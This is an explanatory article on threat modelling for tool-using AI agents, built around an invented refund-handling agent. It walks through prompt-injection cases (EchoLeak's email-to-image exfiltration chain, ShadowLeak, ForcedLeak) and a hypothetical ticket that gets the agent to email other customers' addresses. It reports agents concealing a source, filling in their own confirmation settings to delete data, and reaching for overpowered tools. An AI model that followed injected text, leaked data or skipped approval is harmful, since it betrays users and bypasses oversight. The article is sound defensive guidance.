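# Lightweight threat modelling for AI agents that use tools

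## Why tool access changes what a security review must ask

Threat modelling means working out, from a description of a system, what could go wrong with its security and what to do about it. Software teams do it for websites, phone apps and payment systems, ideally before release, while the design is still easy to change. Applying it to AI agents is newer. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps by calling tools, which are functions that let the program read data or act, such as searching a database or sending an email.

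A language model without tools can only produce text, so a security review mainly checks whether that text is false, offensive or reveals confidential information. When the model has tools, its text also triggers actions. Suppose an online shop lets an agent read customers' tickets and pay refunds. Reviewers then have to ask who can write text that reaches the agent, and what those people could get the agent to do with its tools.

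### How an agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent, uses tools. The program first assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model will receive: standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. It then sends the prompt to the model, which replies with either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model replies with a message, and a single turn can contain hundreds of calls.

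Tool output enters the prompt as text alongside everything else. It usually stays there, because when the user writes again, the agent's program includes the earlier messages and tool calls in the new prompt. A web page that the agent fetched at the start can therefore still influence a payment it makes much later. Codex also accepts tools from outside suppliers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The sandbox that restricts Codex's own command-line tool does not cover MCP tools, so their suppliers have to build in their own limits. An MCP supplier can also change the list of available tools during a conversation.

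### Instructions and data in one channel

Each item in a Codex prompt carries a role label, and the labels rank the developer's instructions above the user's. The ranking affects how much weight the model gives an item, but does not prevent it from following a lower-ranked one. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why by comparing the two attacks. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the developer's command separate from the visitor's text so that the database never executes the text. A language model has no such separation, because it receives a single sequence of tokens (fragments of text) and predicts the next one, whoever wrote the earlier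 ones.

Prompt injection exploits this. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is a user who types the instructions into the system. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants them in content the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides an instruction in their CV for the recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve it.

Tool access makes indirect prompt injection dangerous. A direct attacker needs a way to talk to the agent and usually has only the permissions of his own account, whereas an indirect attacker may have no account, and the agent acts with the permissions of whoever is using it. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) argued early on that once an application retrieves text from anywhere and can call other services, an attacker can reach its users remotely. The paper included demonstrations on purpose-built applications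 and on Microsoft's Bing Chat.

Developers can screen incoming text for injection attempts, train models to favour real instructions, or mark outside content as data. David C expects these defences to lower the odds of a successful attack, but thinks it "very possible" that nothing will ever remove the risk completely. That forecast is based on how current models work and may prove wrong, but a team with a release date can hardly plan on that.

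### The confused deputy

The problem of borrowed authority, where a user acts through a program's permissions, is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Staff had given the compiler permission to write files in its own directory so that it could save usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

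The user only named a file, and the compiler used its own permission to write to it, so no break-in was needed. A program is a confused deputy when someone else gets it to use its legitimate authority on their behalf. Hardy concluded that the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the staff gave the compiler the extra permission. A team that adds a tool to a working agent makes the same kind of change.

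Hardy's remedy was to have a program present, with each request, the specific authority it relies on. The compiler would have opened the debugging file on the user's authority, so the attempt to write to the billing file would have failed. A language model cannot do this by itself, because text from the developer, the user and any stranger is already combined in the prompt when it requests a tool call. David C therefore calls such systems "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the tools. This is pessimistic for an agent whose defences stop most attempts, but it is practical because a team can establish what its own tools do without having to predict whether the model will fall for a given email, which nobody can do.

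### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions by searching the company's mailboxes, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats and adding what it finds to the prompt. Only people inside the company can use Copilot, but *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, extracted data from it by sending a single email from outside.

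1. The attacker emails an employee. The message reads as a request to the human recipient and never mentions Copilot or AI, so Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts does not flag it.
2. The employee later asks Copilot an ordinary work question. The email is long and repeats the attack instructions under headings such as staff onboarding and leave of absence, which makes Copilot's search likely to pull in some part of it for questions on many topics.
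3. Following those instructions, the model takes the most sensitive item in its context and writes it into a web address on the attacker's server.
4. Copilot strips external links from its answers, but the filter misses a less common notation for them. The researchers used that notation for an image, since a browser fetches images automatically and the employee then has nothing to click.
5. The browser loads images only from approved sites. One approved Microsoft Teams address will fetch any other address that a request contains, so the browser contacts Teams, and Teams contacts the attacker's server with the secret in the address.

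The email also included an instruction, worded as if for its recipient, that for compliance reasons the email should never be mentioned. Copilot followed the instruction and left the email out of the sources for its answer.

This attack was a demonstration by researchers. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) says that the flaw was reported privately to Microsoft in January 2025, fixed on Microsoft's servers in May and made public on 11 June. It also cites Microsoft's statement that there was no evidence of use against real targets. The paper's subtitle calls the exploit "real-world", which is accurate only in the sense that it affected a real product, not a real victim. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Almost all the technical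 detail comes from Aim, which sells protection against such attacks and recommends it at the end of Ravia's article. That is a reason to discount Ravia's claims that everyone else's guardrails are inadequate, but it casts little doubt on the flaw itself, which Microsoft acknowledged and fixed.

Ravia considers step 3 central to the attack and calls it an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside the organisation directs the model to data inside it. He compares the email to a low-privilege program that gets a privileged one to open files for it, which is the same problem Hardy described with his compiler.

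A reviewer who checked each part separately could have approved most of this system. The mail server delivered a message with no malware in it. Copilot read only what the employee was entitled to read, the browser loaded content only from addresses on its list, and Teams fetched an address on request. The classifier and the link filter did fail, but they would have passed a test that used obvious attacks. Copilot's powers would not have raised much alarm at a glance either, since, as Reddy and Gujral note, it could not send an email on its own. The attack only needed it to display an image. If the agent had been given a tool for emailing any address, the attacker could have skipped steps 4 and 5.

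*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes ShadowLeak, a flaw similar to EchoLeak that arose when a user connected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to Gmail. Hidden text in an email led the agent to search the inbox and then visit an attacker's URL that contained the results. The request came from the service's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might not have recorded it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and it was fixed in early August. As with EchoLeak, there was no evidence of victims.

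### Four questions and a boundary

Threat modelling is a way to look for such paths before an attacker does. Most current versions follow four questions. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) traces their wording to work between 2006 and 2014. Shostack is a consultant who earlier led the design of a threat-modelling tool at Microsoft.

A team begins with "What are we working on?" and usually answers with a sketch. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because "building" encourages people to revisit the whole system, including parts nobody is about to change. The second question, "What can go wrong?", is phrased so that people without security training can answer it and nobody has to argue over what counts as a threat. In answer to "What are we going to do about it?", the team can reduce a risk, remove it by dropping a feature, pass it to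 someone else, or knowingly accept it. "Did we do a good job?" covers both the result and the effort, including whether anyone filed the tickets and whether the participants would do it again. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners including Shostack, has "good enough job" instead. Shostack accepts that this wording helps beginners, but finds it hard to say what would be enough.

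For an agent, much depends on where the team draws the trust boundaries when it answers the opening question. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. MDN's *Threat modeling*, a guide for web developers, explains that one such boundary on an ordinary website lies where a visitor's input enters the site's code, and developers can check the input there. In EchoLeak, a stranger's email and the company's files were in the same prompt, and the model enforces no boundary within a prompt. The team therefore has to put its checks at the points it controls, which are where text enters the prompt and where a tool call or a displayed answer leaves the model.

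### From an hour to several weeks

The four questions can be answered with more or less work. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the body that sets web standards, describes the simplest threat model as a picture of the system, a set of threats and a response to each. For its own standards, W3C wants more, including a dictionary that describes every component and data flow in the picture.

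A lightweight method is one that a product team can finish in minutes or a few hours without a security specialist. A formal method prescribes how to model the system and gives a systematic procedure for covering the model, but it need not involve mathematical proof. Methods range between these two extremes. Shostack (2022), in *Fast, Cheap, Good*, puts a role-playing exercise called Security Fictions at 15 to 60 minutes and his own card game, Elevation of Privilege, at about an hour, while more detailed practices take days or weeks. Some material can be used either way. For example, a team can run through STRIDE, a list of six threat categories, once for a whole product, or repeat it for every component, which takes longer but misses fewer threats.

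Shostack argues for lightweight methods because many organisations do no security work at all, so the alternative to an hour's exercise is often nothing. He adds that some flaws take little expertise to find, and that if developers catch those, specialists can spend their time on the rest. His evidence is anecdotes and a thought experiment about how flaws are distributed, and his own game is one of the methods compared, so his argument is better read as a reasonable hypothesis than as a finding. EchoLeak fits it fairly well. In an hour, a product team would probably not have discovered the Teams address that the attack used to get data out, but it could have noticed that anyone in the world can put text into the prompt beside confidential files, and asked how data could leave the system.

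### What organisations do

Large organisations seem to take a pragmatic approach to threat modelling. *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) draws on ten interviews, held between August 2022 and February 2023, with 13 people in dedicated security roles at seven organisations, each with thousands of employees. A session typically brought together the developers, the product owner, an architect and a facilitator from the security team. They drew the system, sometimes on a whiteboard and often as a data flow diagram (which shows outside parties, processes, data stores and the flows between them), then used STRIDE loosely to prompt ideas. They usually stopped when they had covered every element or ran out of new threats. Interviewees valued the discussion more than the resulting document, and many saw developers' greater security awareness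 as an important benefit in itself.

Follow-up after the session was the weak point, as it was mostly ad hoc and depended on the team and its product owner. Everyone agreed that threat models need regular revision, but most organisations made them once and seldom updated them. Security teams had a backlog of high-risk live systems, which left them less time for new designs. It was also unclear whether developers could manage without a specialist. One interviewee thought they were "perfectly capable" after seeing it done once, except for the last 5% that only a security expert would spot.

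The study probably makes the practice of threat modelling look better than it is. Its sponsor, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, supplied the contacts, most interviewees were advocates of threat modelling, and the sample included no organisation that had tried it and given up. The interviews also covered conventional software and infrastructure, not agents. The habit of modelling only once looks even riskier for agents, because an outside supplier can change an MCP tool after release and make the threat model out of date, even if the team has not changed its own code.

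## Writing down what the agent reads, reaches and changes

A team can answer "What are we working on?" on a single page, which is short enough to correct whenever a tool changes. The running example here is an invented online shop with an agent that handles refund requests. The agent reads a customer's ticket with `read_ticket`, finds the purchase with `look_up_order`, and can check a claim on the web, such as on a courier's tracking page, with `fetch_web_page`. If the complaint seems fair, it refunds up to $200 with `issue_refund` and writes to the customer with `send_email`, which accepts any address. It also has a memory that lasts between sessions, so returning customers do not have to start over.

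### Seven entries

Microsoft's February 2026 guidance, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, advises teams to identify what they are protecting before they consider attacks. These assets include users' trust and the integrity of the agent's instructions and actions, as well as databases and credentials. Teams should then work out what the system must never do, and describe how it builds its prompts, which outside data it takes in, which tools it can call and where a person has to approve an action. They can record all of this in seven entries.

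1. The purpose, in a sentence or two that is narrow enough to rule things out. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may both be within its limits, but nobody authorised it to enter into a contract. The refund agent's purpose is to settle complaints about the shop's own orders under its returns policy.
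2. The tool inventory, a table with a row for each tool and one for the memory.
3. The sources of untrusted input, meaning any text or file reaching the agent that someone outside the team could have written or altered. Microsoft treats the code that assembles the prompt as a security boundary in its own right, and following that code is the surest way to complete this entry. The refund agent takes in tickets, web pages and whatever customers typed into their orders.
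4. What the memory keeps, for how long, and whether notes from one customer's session can appear in another's. The refund agent saves a summary of every case in one shared store, with no expiry date.
5. Where a person must approve, who that person is, and which part of the system holds the action until they answer. Nobody approves the refund agent's payments, because the shop set the $200 limit so that staff would not have to.
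6. What the agent must never do, with the control that prevents it or the words "none yet". For example, the refund agent must never send one customer's details to another person, and nothing yet prevents it.
7. The assumptions, which are statements the team relies on but has not checked. One is that `fetch_web_page` cannot open pages on the shop's internal network. Another is that the payment system enforces the $200 limit, and that it is not just a line in the prompt.

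The sixth entry can easily become a list of rules that nothing enforces. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber agencies from five countries, recommends both explicit "do-not-do" rules and hard constraints such as deny lists. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, is clearer about which to prefer. It recommends using access controls to block calls to any tool the agent should not use, because a prompt telling the agent not to use it is less reliable.

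### The tool inventory

The inventory has five columns besides the tool's name.

"Data read" covers everything the tool could return with its current permissions, even if the agent normally requests much less. "State changed" covers every lasting effect, including effects outside the company. A web request counts as a state change, even though it looks like reading, because the requested address can carry data to whoever runs the server, as it did in EchoLeak. "Credentials used" lists the account that makes the call and anyone else who uses that account. This entry can reveal a confused deputy, since the agent may be acting for a customer with the authority of the whole shop.

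"Can it be undone?" refers to the effect in the world, which may remain after the database record is gone. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, and can reschedule them, with one that emails people outside the organisation. It adds that a change is hard to reverse once it creates an obligation such as a sale. OpenAI similarly says that reading confidential data may change nothing, but disclosing it often cannot be undone.

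The last column, "Who can write the returned text?", lists the people who could have written any of the tool's output, no matter how many systems the text has passed through since.

| Tool | Data read | State changed | Credentials used | Can it be undone? | Who can write the returned text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | Any ticket, with attachments and contact details | None | Helpdesk account that can open every ticket | Nothing to undo | Anyone who fills in the contact form |
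| `look_up_order` | Any customer's orders, name and address | None | Back-office key, also used by the warehouse software | Nothing to undo | The shop, and customers through names, delivery notes and gift messages |
| `fetch_web_page` | Any public web page | None in the shop, but an outside server receives the requested address | None | No | Anyone who can publish on the web |
| `issue_refund` | Confirmation of the payment | Pays out up to $200 per call | The same back-office key | Rarely, as the shop would have to ask for the money back | The payment company |
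| `send_email` | Delivery status | Sends any text to any address | The shop's support mailbox | No | The shop's mail server, and the recipient's server if it rejects the message |
| Memory | Summaries of all past cases | Adds notes that later sessions load | The agent's own store | The note can be deleted, but actions based on it remain | The model, drawing on tickets, orders and web pages |

*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes a more elaborate version of this table, a capability profile, as the first stage of a governance framework. A team using it divides the agent's work into planning, acting, observing and reflecting, then uses the code, configuration and documentation to list the tools, interfaces and other resources available in each phase. Going phase by phase should help the team find resources that are not tools. For instance, if the program loads the memory into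 the prompt before the agent starts planning, no tool call will reveal it, which is why the memory has its own row above.

The team then matches each capability to a category in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 risks, and adds a scenario. In one example, a hospital's diagnostic agent has access to patient records. The matching risk is covert data exfiltration, and the scenario is that the agent leaks identifiable details while summarising a case. These entries later become access rules, such as read-only access to the records.

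Khan and colleagues' example register has no columns for credentials, reversibility or who wrote the returned text. It records conclusions about risk without the facts a reader would need to check them. The facts are the better choice for a single page, because a developer can supply them without learning a catalogue of risks. But the choice between formats rests on reasoning alone. Khan and colleagues present a plan for validating their framework but no results, and Microsoft gives no figures on how well its advice works.

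### What the refund agent's page already reveals

The table already shows several problems with the refund agent, before anyone has looked for an attack. One is that the agent has more permission than it needs. It needs only the orders of the customer who wrote the ticket, but `look_up_order` can read every customer's. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe the same problem in a calendar bot that can see all meetings instead of only the requesting user's. Excess permissions also tend to build up. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes servers that request wider access for each new feature and keep it after the feature is removed.

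A team can't assume that an agent will leave a spare permission unused, even when no attacker is involved. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models on tasks where they had a choice of tools and a less powerful one was enough. Most of the models sometimes chose a more powerful tool than they needed, and they did so considerably more often after a tool had failed.

Another problem is that the back-office key appears in two rows. `look_up_order` and `issue_refund` share it, so a tool that only needs to read orders has a key that can pay out money. The warehouse software uses the key too, so nobody can tell from the payment log which program made a refund, and cancelling the key during an attack would also stop the warehouse. OpenAI advises against giving agents shared or long-lived credentials. The shop could issue the agent two keys of its own, one for reading orders and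 one for making refunds.

Three of the tools have effects the shop cannot reliably undo, and no person approves any of them. Whoever writes the table must also specify what the $200 limit applies to. If it applies to each call, ten calls can pay out $2,000.

IMDA's framework describes how Dayos, a business automation company, decided which internal IT requests its agent could handle alone. Dayos scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether it could be reversed, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, were minor and fully reversible, and the agent handles these without an engineer, subject to an audit every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include changes to security settings and permissions. The framework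 reports Dayos's savings on licences but no error rates, so the example doesn't show how safe the procedure was. It also doesn't settle how to treat the refund agent's $20 refund, which is minor but hard to reverse. A shop could reasonably allow single refunds of that size and still require approval once the total for a customer or a day passes some amount.

Rows can also be more dangerous together than separately, and checks such as the Rule of Two work on such combinations.

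### Who writes it, when and where

The developer who connects the tools is the best person to draft the inventory, since the answers are in code and configuration he is already using. He should not decide alone which losses the business can accept. In IMDA's example division of responsibilities, product teams define an agent's design and requirements, while security teams set baseline protections and carry out regular threat modelling. For a single page, the product owner can decide on the purpose, the approvals and the "never do" entry, and a security specialist, if the company has one, can read the page. One named person should be responsible for the page, because Verreydt and colleagues found ad hoc follow-up.

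Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, a companion to the February guidance, treats documenting data flows, trust boundaries and tool permissions as part of the design phase. Restricting `send_email` to the address on the ticket is a small change early on, but after release it could disrupt someone in another department who relies on the agent to email suppliers. The team should draft the page during design, but many cells will be guesses at that stage, so it should check every cell against the finished agent before release.

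OpenAI recommends a new review whenever an agent gains tools, data access or autonomy, or moves to a different environment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical case of what can happen without one. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to email, contracts and financial systems, and evaluates those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents gradually come to trust the agent's output. An attacker who compromises a minor tool then inherits all of the agent's access, and can change contracts and approve payments under its name.

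A useful table has one row for each action. OpenAI points out that searching tickets, changing records, sending messages outside and administering a service carry different risks, even when one product provides them all. A row labelled "helpdesk integration" hides those differences. If the table doesn't fit on a page, the team can merge read-only tools that use the same credentials and return content from the same outside authors, and if it still doesn't fit, the agent probably has too many tools.

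The page is best kept beside the agent's code, where a reviewer can see a new tool and its new row in the same change. Larger organisations also need to find all their agents. The practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that a register of agents and their owners has to come first. One said, "You have to start with a catalog, because the rest is very complex". They also wanted a card for each agent that lists its connected tools and level of autonomy, with evidence that the agent has only the access it needs. A register entry that links to the page would cover most of this without a second copy to maintain.

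AWS, Amazon's cloud division, considers a list of approved tools effective only if the system enforces it while the agent is running by refusing calls to unlisted tools. If the program reads its permitted tools from the inventory, nobody can add a tool without adding a row, though the other cells can still be wrong.

### How the page misleads

Microsoft warns that threat modelling works only when it starts from the system as it really operates, and that design documents simplify. A page written during design is itself a design document, so it has the same weakness. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), which grades released agents from zero to seven, addresses this by recording separately how good a safeguard is and how strong the evidence for it is. It ranks documentation as the weakest evidence and independent testing as the strongest. The 30 public agents it graded from code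 and documentation alone could not score above two, because the higher levels require safeguards to have worked in actual runs, so this limit is not a measure of the agents' quality. The page's author can make a similar distinction by noting beside each cell whether someone has tested it, read it in the configuration or only assumed it.

The plan and the actual system may differ most on human approval. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often an agent has to wait for a person before it uses a destructive MCP tool. Its definition of "destructive" includes sending messages and moving money, so it would cover both `send_email` and `issue_refund`. In a sample of 1,000 code repositories from the official MCP registry, an estimated 90% of destructive tools had no confirmation step of their own. Of 41 open-source applications and development kits that connect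 agents to such tools, 32 had no approval step by default. When the researchers paired the tools with the 25 applications in that group, nothing enforced human approval in about 61% of the pairs. Adding seven closed-source applications reduced the figure to 47.5%, so whether approval is enforced depends a good deal on which products a team uses.

The developers of an application and of a tool server can easily assume that the other's software asks a person for confirmation. One server skips its own confirmation by default because its developer expects the application to handle it. Other tools have a "confirm" setting that the model can fill in itself, without involving a person. Yao and colleagues tested such a tool by planting an instruction to delete a note. Even when the planted text did not mention the setting, the models filled it in and deleted the note in 127 of 169 attempts. An entry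 such as "A person approves large refunds" therefore also has to name the component that blocks the call until the person approves, and someone should check that the component does block it.

Tools from outside suppliers can lead to a different error, because the quickest way to fill in their rows is to copy the suppliers' descriptions, which may not match the code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. They found a mismatch in 9.93% of the tools, and 35% of the servers had at least one such tool. About a quarter of the mismatches were side effects that the description left out, such as changing stored data or sending it elsewhere. They illustrate this with a weather tool that also saves the city a user asked about and reports the query to an analytics service. Another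 11.3% of the tools had no description. The researchers used a language model to find the mismatches. When they checked 200 tools that it had passed, they found five it should have flagged, so the true share of mismatched tools is probably somewhat higher.

Most of the mismatches would not help an attacker. In the most common kind, the description overstated what the code did, and 8% of the servers accounted for 60% of all cases. But an undeclared side effect leads to a wrong answer under "State changed" in the inventory, so the developer should fill in that cell from the code, or from the permissions on the tool's account if the code is not available. A correct answer can also become outdated, because an update may give a read-only connector the ability to write, as OpenAI notes. AWS advises teams to pin the version of each approved tool so that agents do not pick up an unreviewed one.

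The tool descriptions are also untrusted input, because an outside supplier wrote them and the model reads them before it makes any call. They are easy to miss because the last column of the inventory covers only what a tool returns. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. If the shop got `fetch_web_page` from an MCP supplier, the tool's description would belong in the third entry, next to tickets and web pages.

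The third mistake is to trust data because it is stored inside the company. ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's agent-building platform Agentforce, is an example. According to The Hacker News (2025), it affected organisations that used Agentforce with the Web-to-Lead feature, and the security company Noma reported it to Salesforce in July 2025. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* explains that Web-to-Lead creates web forms for outsiders, such as conference attendees, to fill in. Noma put instructions into such a form. Salesforce stored the text as customer data, and an agent that later read the record could follow the instructions and send other customer data to the attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce has since fixed the flaw by restricting the web addresses involved and securing an expired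 domain that an attacker could have used. Like Aim, Noma sells security for AI agents, but Salesforce's fix supports its account.

An inventory of that agent could easily have wrongly listed the customer database as internal and trusted. A first draft for the refund agent would probably make the same mistake with `look_up_order`, naming "the shop" as the author of its output because the data comes from the shop's own database. The developer has to trace each field back to whoever typed it. IMDA recommends a systematic form of this called taint tracing, in which a team maps how untrusted data moves through all of a system's workflows. In the refund agent, a gift message can pass through `look_up_order` into a case summary, and from there into the shared memory. Text that a stranger typed at the checkout in March can then be in the prompt when the agent decides on someone else's refund in June.

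## Checking for dangerous combinations of access

The refund agent can read every customer's address with `look_up_order` and email anyone with `send_email`. Neither tool can leak the addresses alone, but an agent that has both and also reads strangers' text could be tricked into emailing them out. Reading the inventory one row at a time can miss this danger. Two published checks look for such combinations, and a team that has filled in its inventory can probably run either in a few minutes.

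### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent three capabilities at once. Willison is the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". His three capabilities are:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for text or images that an attacker controls to reach the model;
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data to the attacker.

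An attacker can then plant instructions that make the agent collect the data and send it out. Removing any one of these capabilities stops the theft. External communication is the easiest to overlook, since in EchoLeak a request for an image was enough to send data out.

The three capabilities usually come from different tools. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers. They confirmed that 1,062 had at least one of the capabilities in a form an attacker could use, but only two had all three. They then built ten chains of three tools, mostly by combining tools from different servers at random, and planted instructions in content the agent would read. The attack worked at least once on nine of the ten chains, and in 36 of 100 trials overall. The most vulnerable chain, on which the attack worked in eight of ten trials, fetched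 a web page, read a file and sent an email, which is close to what the refund agent can do.

Approving tools separately would miss most dangerous combinations. *ToolGuardian* (2026) gives the example of a database reader and a GitHub client. Both pass vetting, but an agent with access to both can read private records and then send them to an outside service.

The trifecta covers only data theft. An attacker who talks the refund agent into paying out $200 has stolen no data, so a team that used this check alone could miss the shop's most obvious loss.

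### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. It allows an agent at most two of these properties within a session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties in one session should not run autonomously. A new session begins when the agent restarts with an empty prompt. A person has to approve the agent's actions, or the team has to validate them in some other reliable way. Meta presents the rule as an interim measure until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

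The refund agent has all three properties. It reads tickets and web pages, can open any customer's orders and use a key that authorises payments, and can issue refunds and send email. Nobody approves its payments, so it breaks the rule.

Some of the boundaries are unclear. In *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), his notes on Meta's post of the same name, a security practitioner asks whether "change state" includes changes to the agent's own memory. He guesses that it doesn't, but thinks it should for agents that keep notes. The refund agent's notes influence later payments, so the shop should count writing them as changing state. He also points out that an inbox is both untrusted and private, so the two are hard to separate. The same is true of a ticket, which contains a stranger's text and a customer's contact details.

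### Three ways to redesign the refund agent

The shop can comply by removing any one property, but the costs differ a good deal.

| Property removed | New design | Cost in usefulness | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Staff read each ticket and give the agent an order number and a reason from a fixed list. The agent sees no web pages, customer notes or old case summaries | Staff do the reading, which is much of the work the agent was meant to save | Customers can still lie to staff |
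| Sensitive access | The agent answers general questions on the ticket page, with contact details stripped out. It has no access to orders, payments or the shop's mailbox | Staff check every purchase and make every refund | The agent can still give wrong answers |
| Changing state or communicating externally | The agent investigates and drafts, and staff release each refund and email. It cannot write to memory or choose web addresses freely | Customers wait for approval, and staff spend some time on every case | Staff may approve a bad draft without reading it properly |

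Removing untrusted input suits an agent that works mainly on a company's own material, such as Meta's example of an internal coding agent that accepts only data from trusted authors. This approach works poorly for the refund agent, because its job is to read strangers' complaints. UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of teaching slides, makes the same point about an agent that reviews code from unknown contributors. When the task requires untrusted input, the team has to remove a different capability.

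The design in the last row probably keeps the most value, because the agent still compares the complaint with the order and the tracking page, then prepares the case for a member of staff to decide. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, likewise considers the outbound route the easiest capability to restrict without making a system much less useful. He cites ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which limits outbound requests, though OpenAI's security chief acknowledges that it removes some functionality and does not recommend it for everyone.

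A shop that finds approval too slow could split the agent so that one part reads tickets and another acts. *Twin Agent* (2026) reports that such designs often lose much of their usefulness. Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, the refund agent could check a courier's page, then permanently lose its outbound tools before opening any orders.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) explain in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* that such switching is risky because text an agent has read stays in the prompt after the agent loses access to the source. They propose that a property, once acquired, should stay with the session until it ends. In their example, an agent reads private code, loses that access and then tries to publish to a public repository, and the system still refuses. Starting a new session does not lift the restriction if the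 agent acquires the same properties again. The drawback is that someone with a good reason to move private code to a public repository needs the owner's approval or a trusted way of passing cleaned-up input to another session. The paper is a proposal with an illustrative simulation, so it does not show how often the restriction would interfere with real work.

### Twelve pairs to inspect

The Rule of Two shows that the shop's agent is dangerous, but not how an attack would unfold. To work that out, the team needs to list attack paths, which are sequences of steps from an input an attacker controls to a harmful result. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends looking for a source, which lets the attacker influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The team can start quickly by writing down only the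 source and sink of each path.

In the inventory, the column on who can write the returned text already identifies the sources, and the "State changed" column identifies the sinks, or outlets. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) similarly sorts tools into trusted retrieval, untrusted retrieval and action. `fetch_web_page` belongs in both the untrusted retrieval and action groups.

The refund agent has three untrusted sources and four outlets, which makes 12 pairs. Delivery notes and gift messages count with the ticket because customers write all of them.

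| Source | Refund | Email | Web request | Memory write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket | A false complaint earns a payment | Other customers' details go to the attacker | Order data leaves inside a web address | A false statement is there for later cases |
| Web page | A fake tracking page "proves" that a parcel was lost | The page's author receives a customer's details | Links on the page lead the agent to spell out private data | An invented courier policy becomes a saved fact |
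| Memory | An old note justifies a new refund | An old note adds an outside address to replies | An old note sends new data to a saved link | A planted note copies itself into new summaries |

For each cell, the team asks what money or data the attacker could reach, what would block the path and whether the shop could undo the result. UT Austin's slides include a similar ten-minute exercise in which students name a source, an asset, a sink and a plausible failure for one agent, then choose controls. The slides recommend the closest scrutiny for outward actions that nobody can reverse.

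The number of pairs grows quickly as tools are added. Twelve pairs can be discussed one by one, but ten sources and fifteen outlets would make 150, which is too many. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) automates the search for dangerous combinations of MCP tools. A language model proposes links between pairs of tools based on their names and summaries, then examines the available code for each chain. People test selected results in a sandbox.

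#### From a ticket to an email

1. The attacker uses the contact form to complain about a missing parcel. The ticket adds that the courier's claims team needs the name and address on every order sent to that street this week, and gives an email address for the team.
2. `read_ticket` puts this text into the prompt.
3. The agent calls `look_up_order`, which returns the neighbours' orders because its key can open any order.
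4. The agent sends the list to the attacker with `send_email`.

Malicious instructions in the ticket can look like ordinary writing. OpenAI describes a 2025 email, disguised as a follow-up about restructuring, which said that the reader's assistant was fully authorised to retrieve and submit an employee's details. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user's request was on a related subject.

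Limiting `send_email` to the address on the ticket would stop the agent from emailing a fake claims team, but the attacker wrote the ticket and can give their own address. Using the address in the order record is better, although an attacker who has bought something from the shop has an order record too. The shop would do more by limiting `look_up_order` to the order whose number and email address match the ticket. The neighbours' details would then never enter the prompt through that tool, so no outlet could leak them. The same limit has to apply to `read_ticket` and the memory, which can also give the agent other customers' details.

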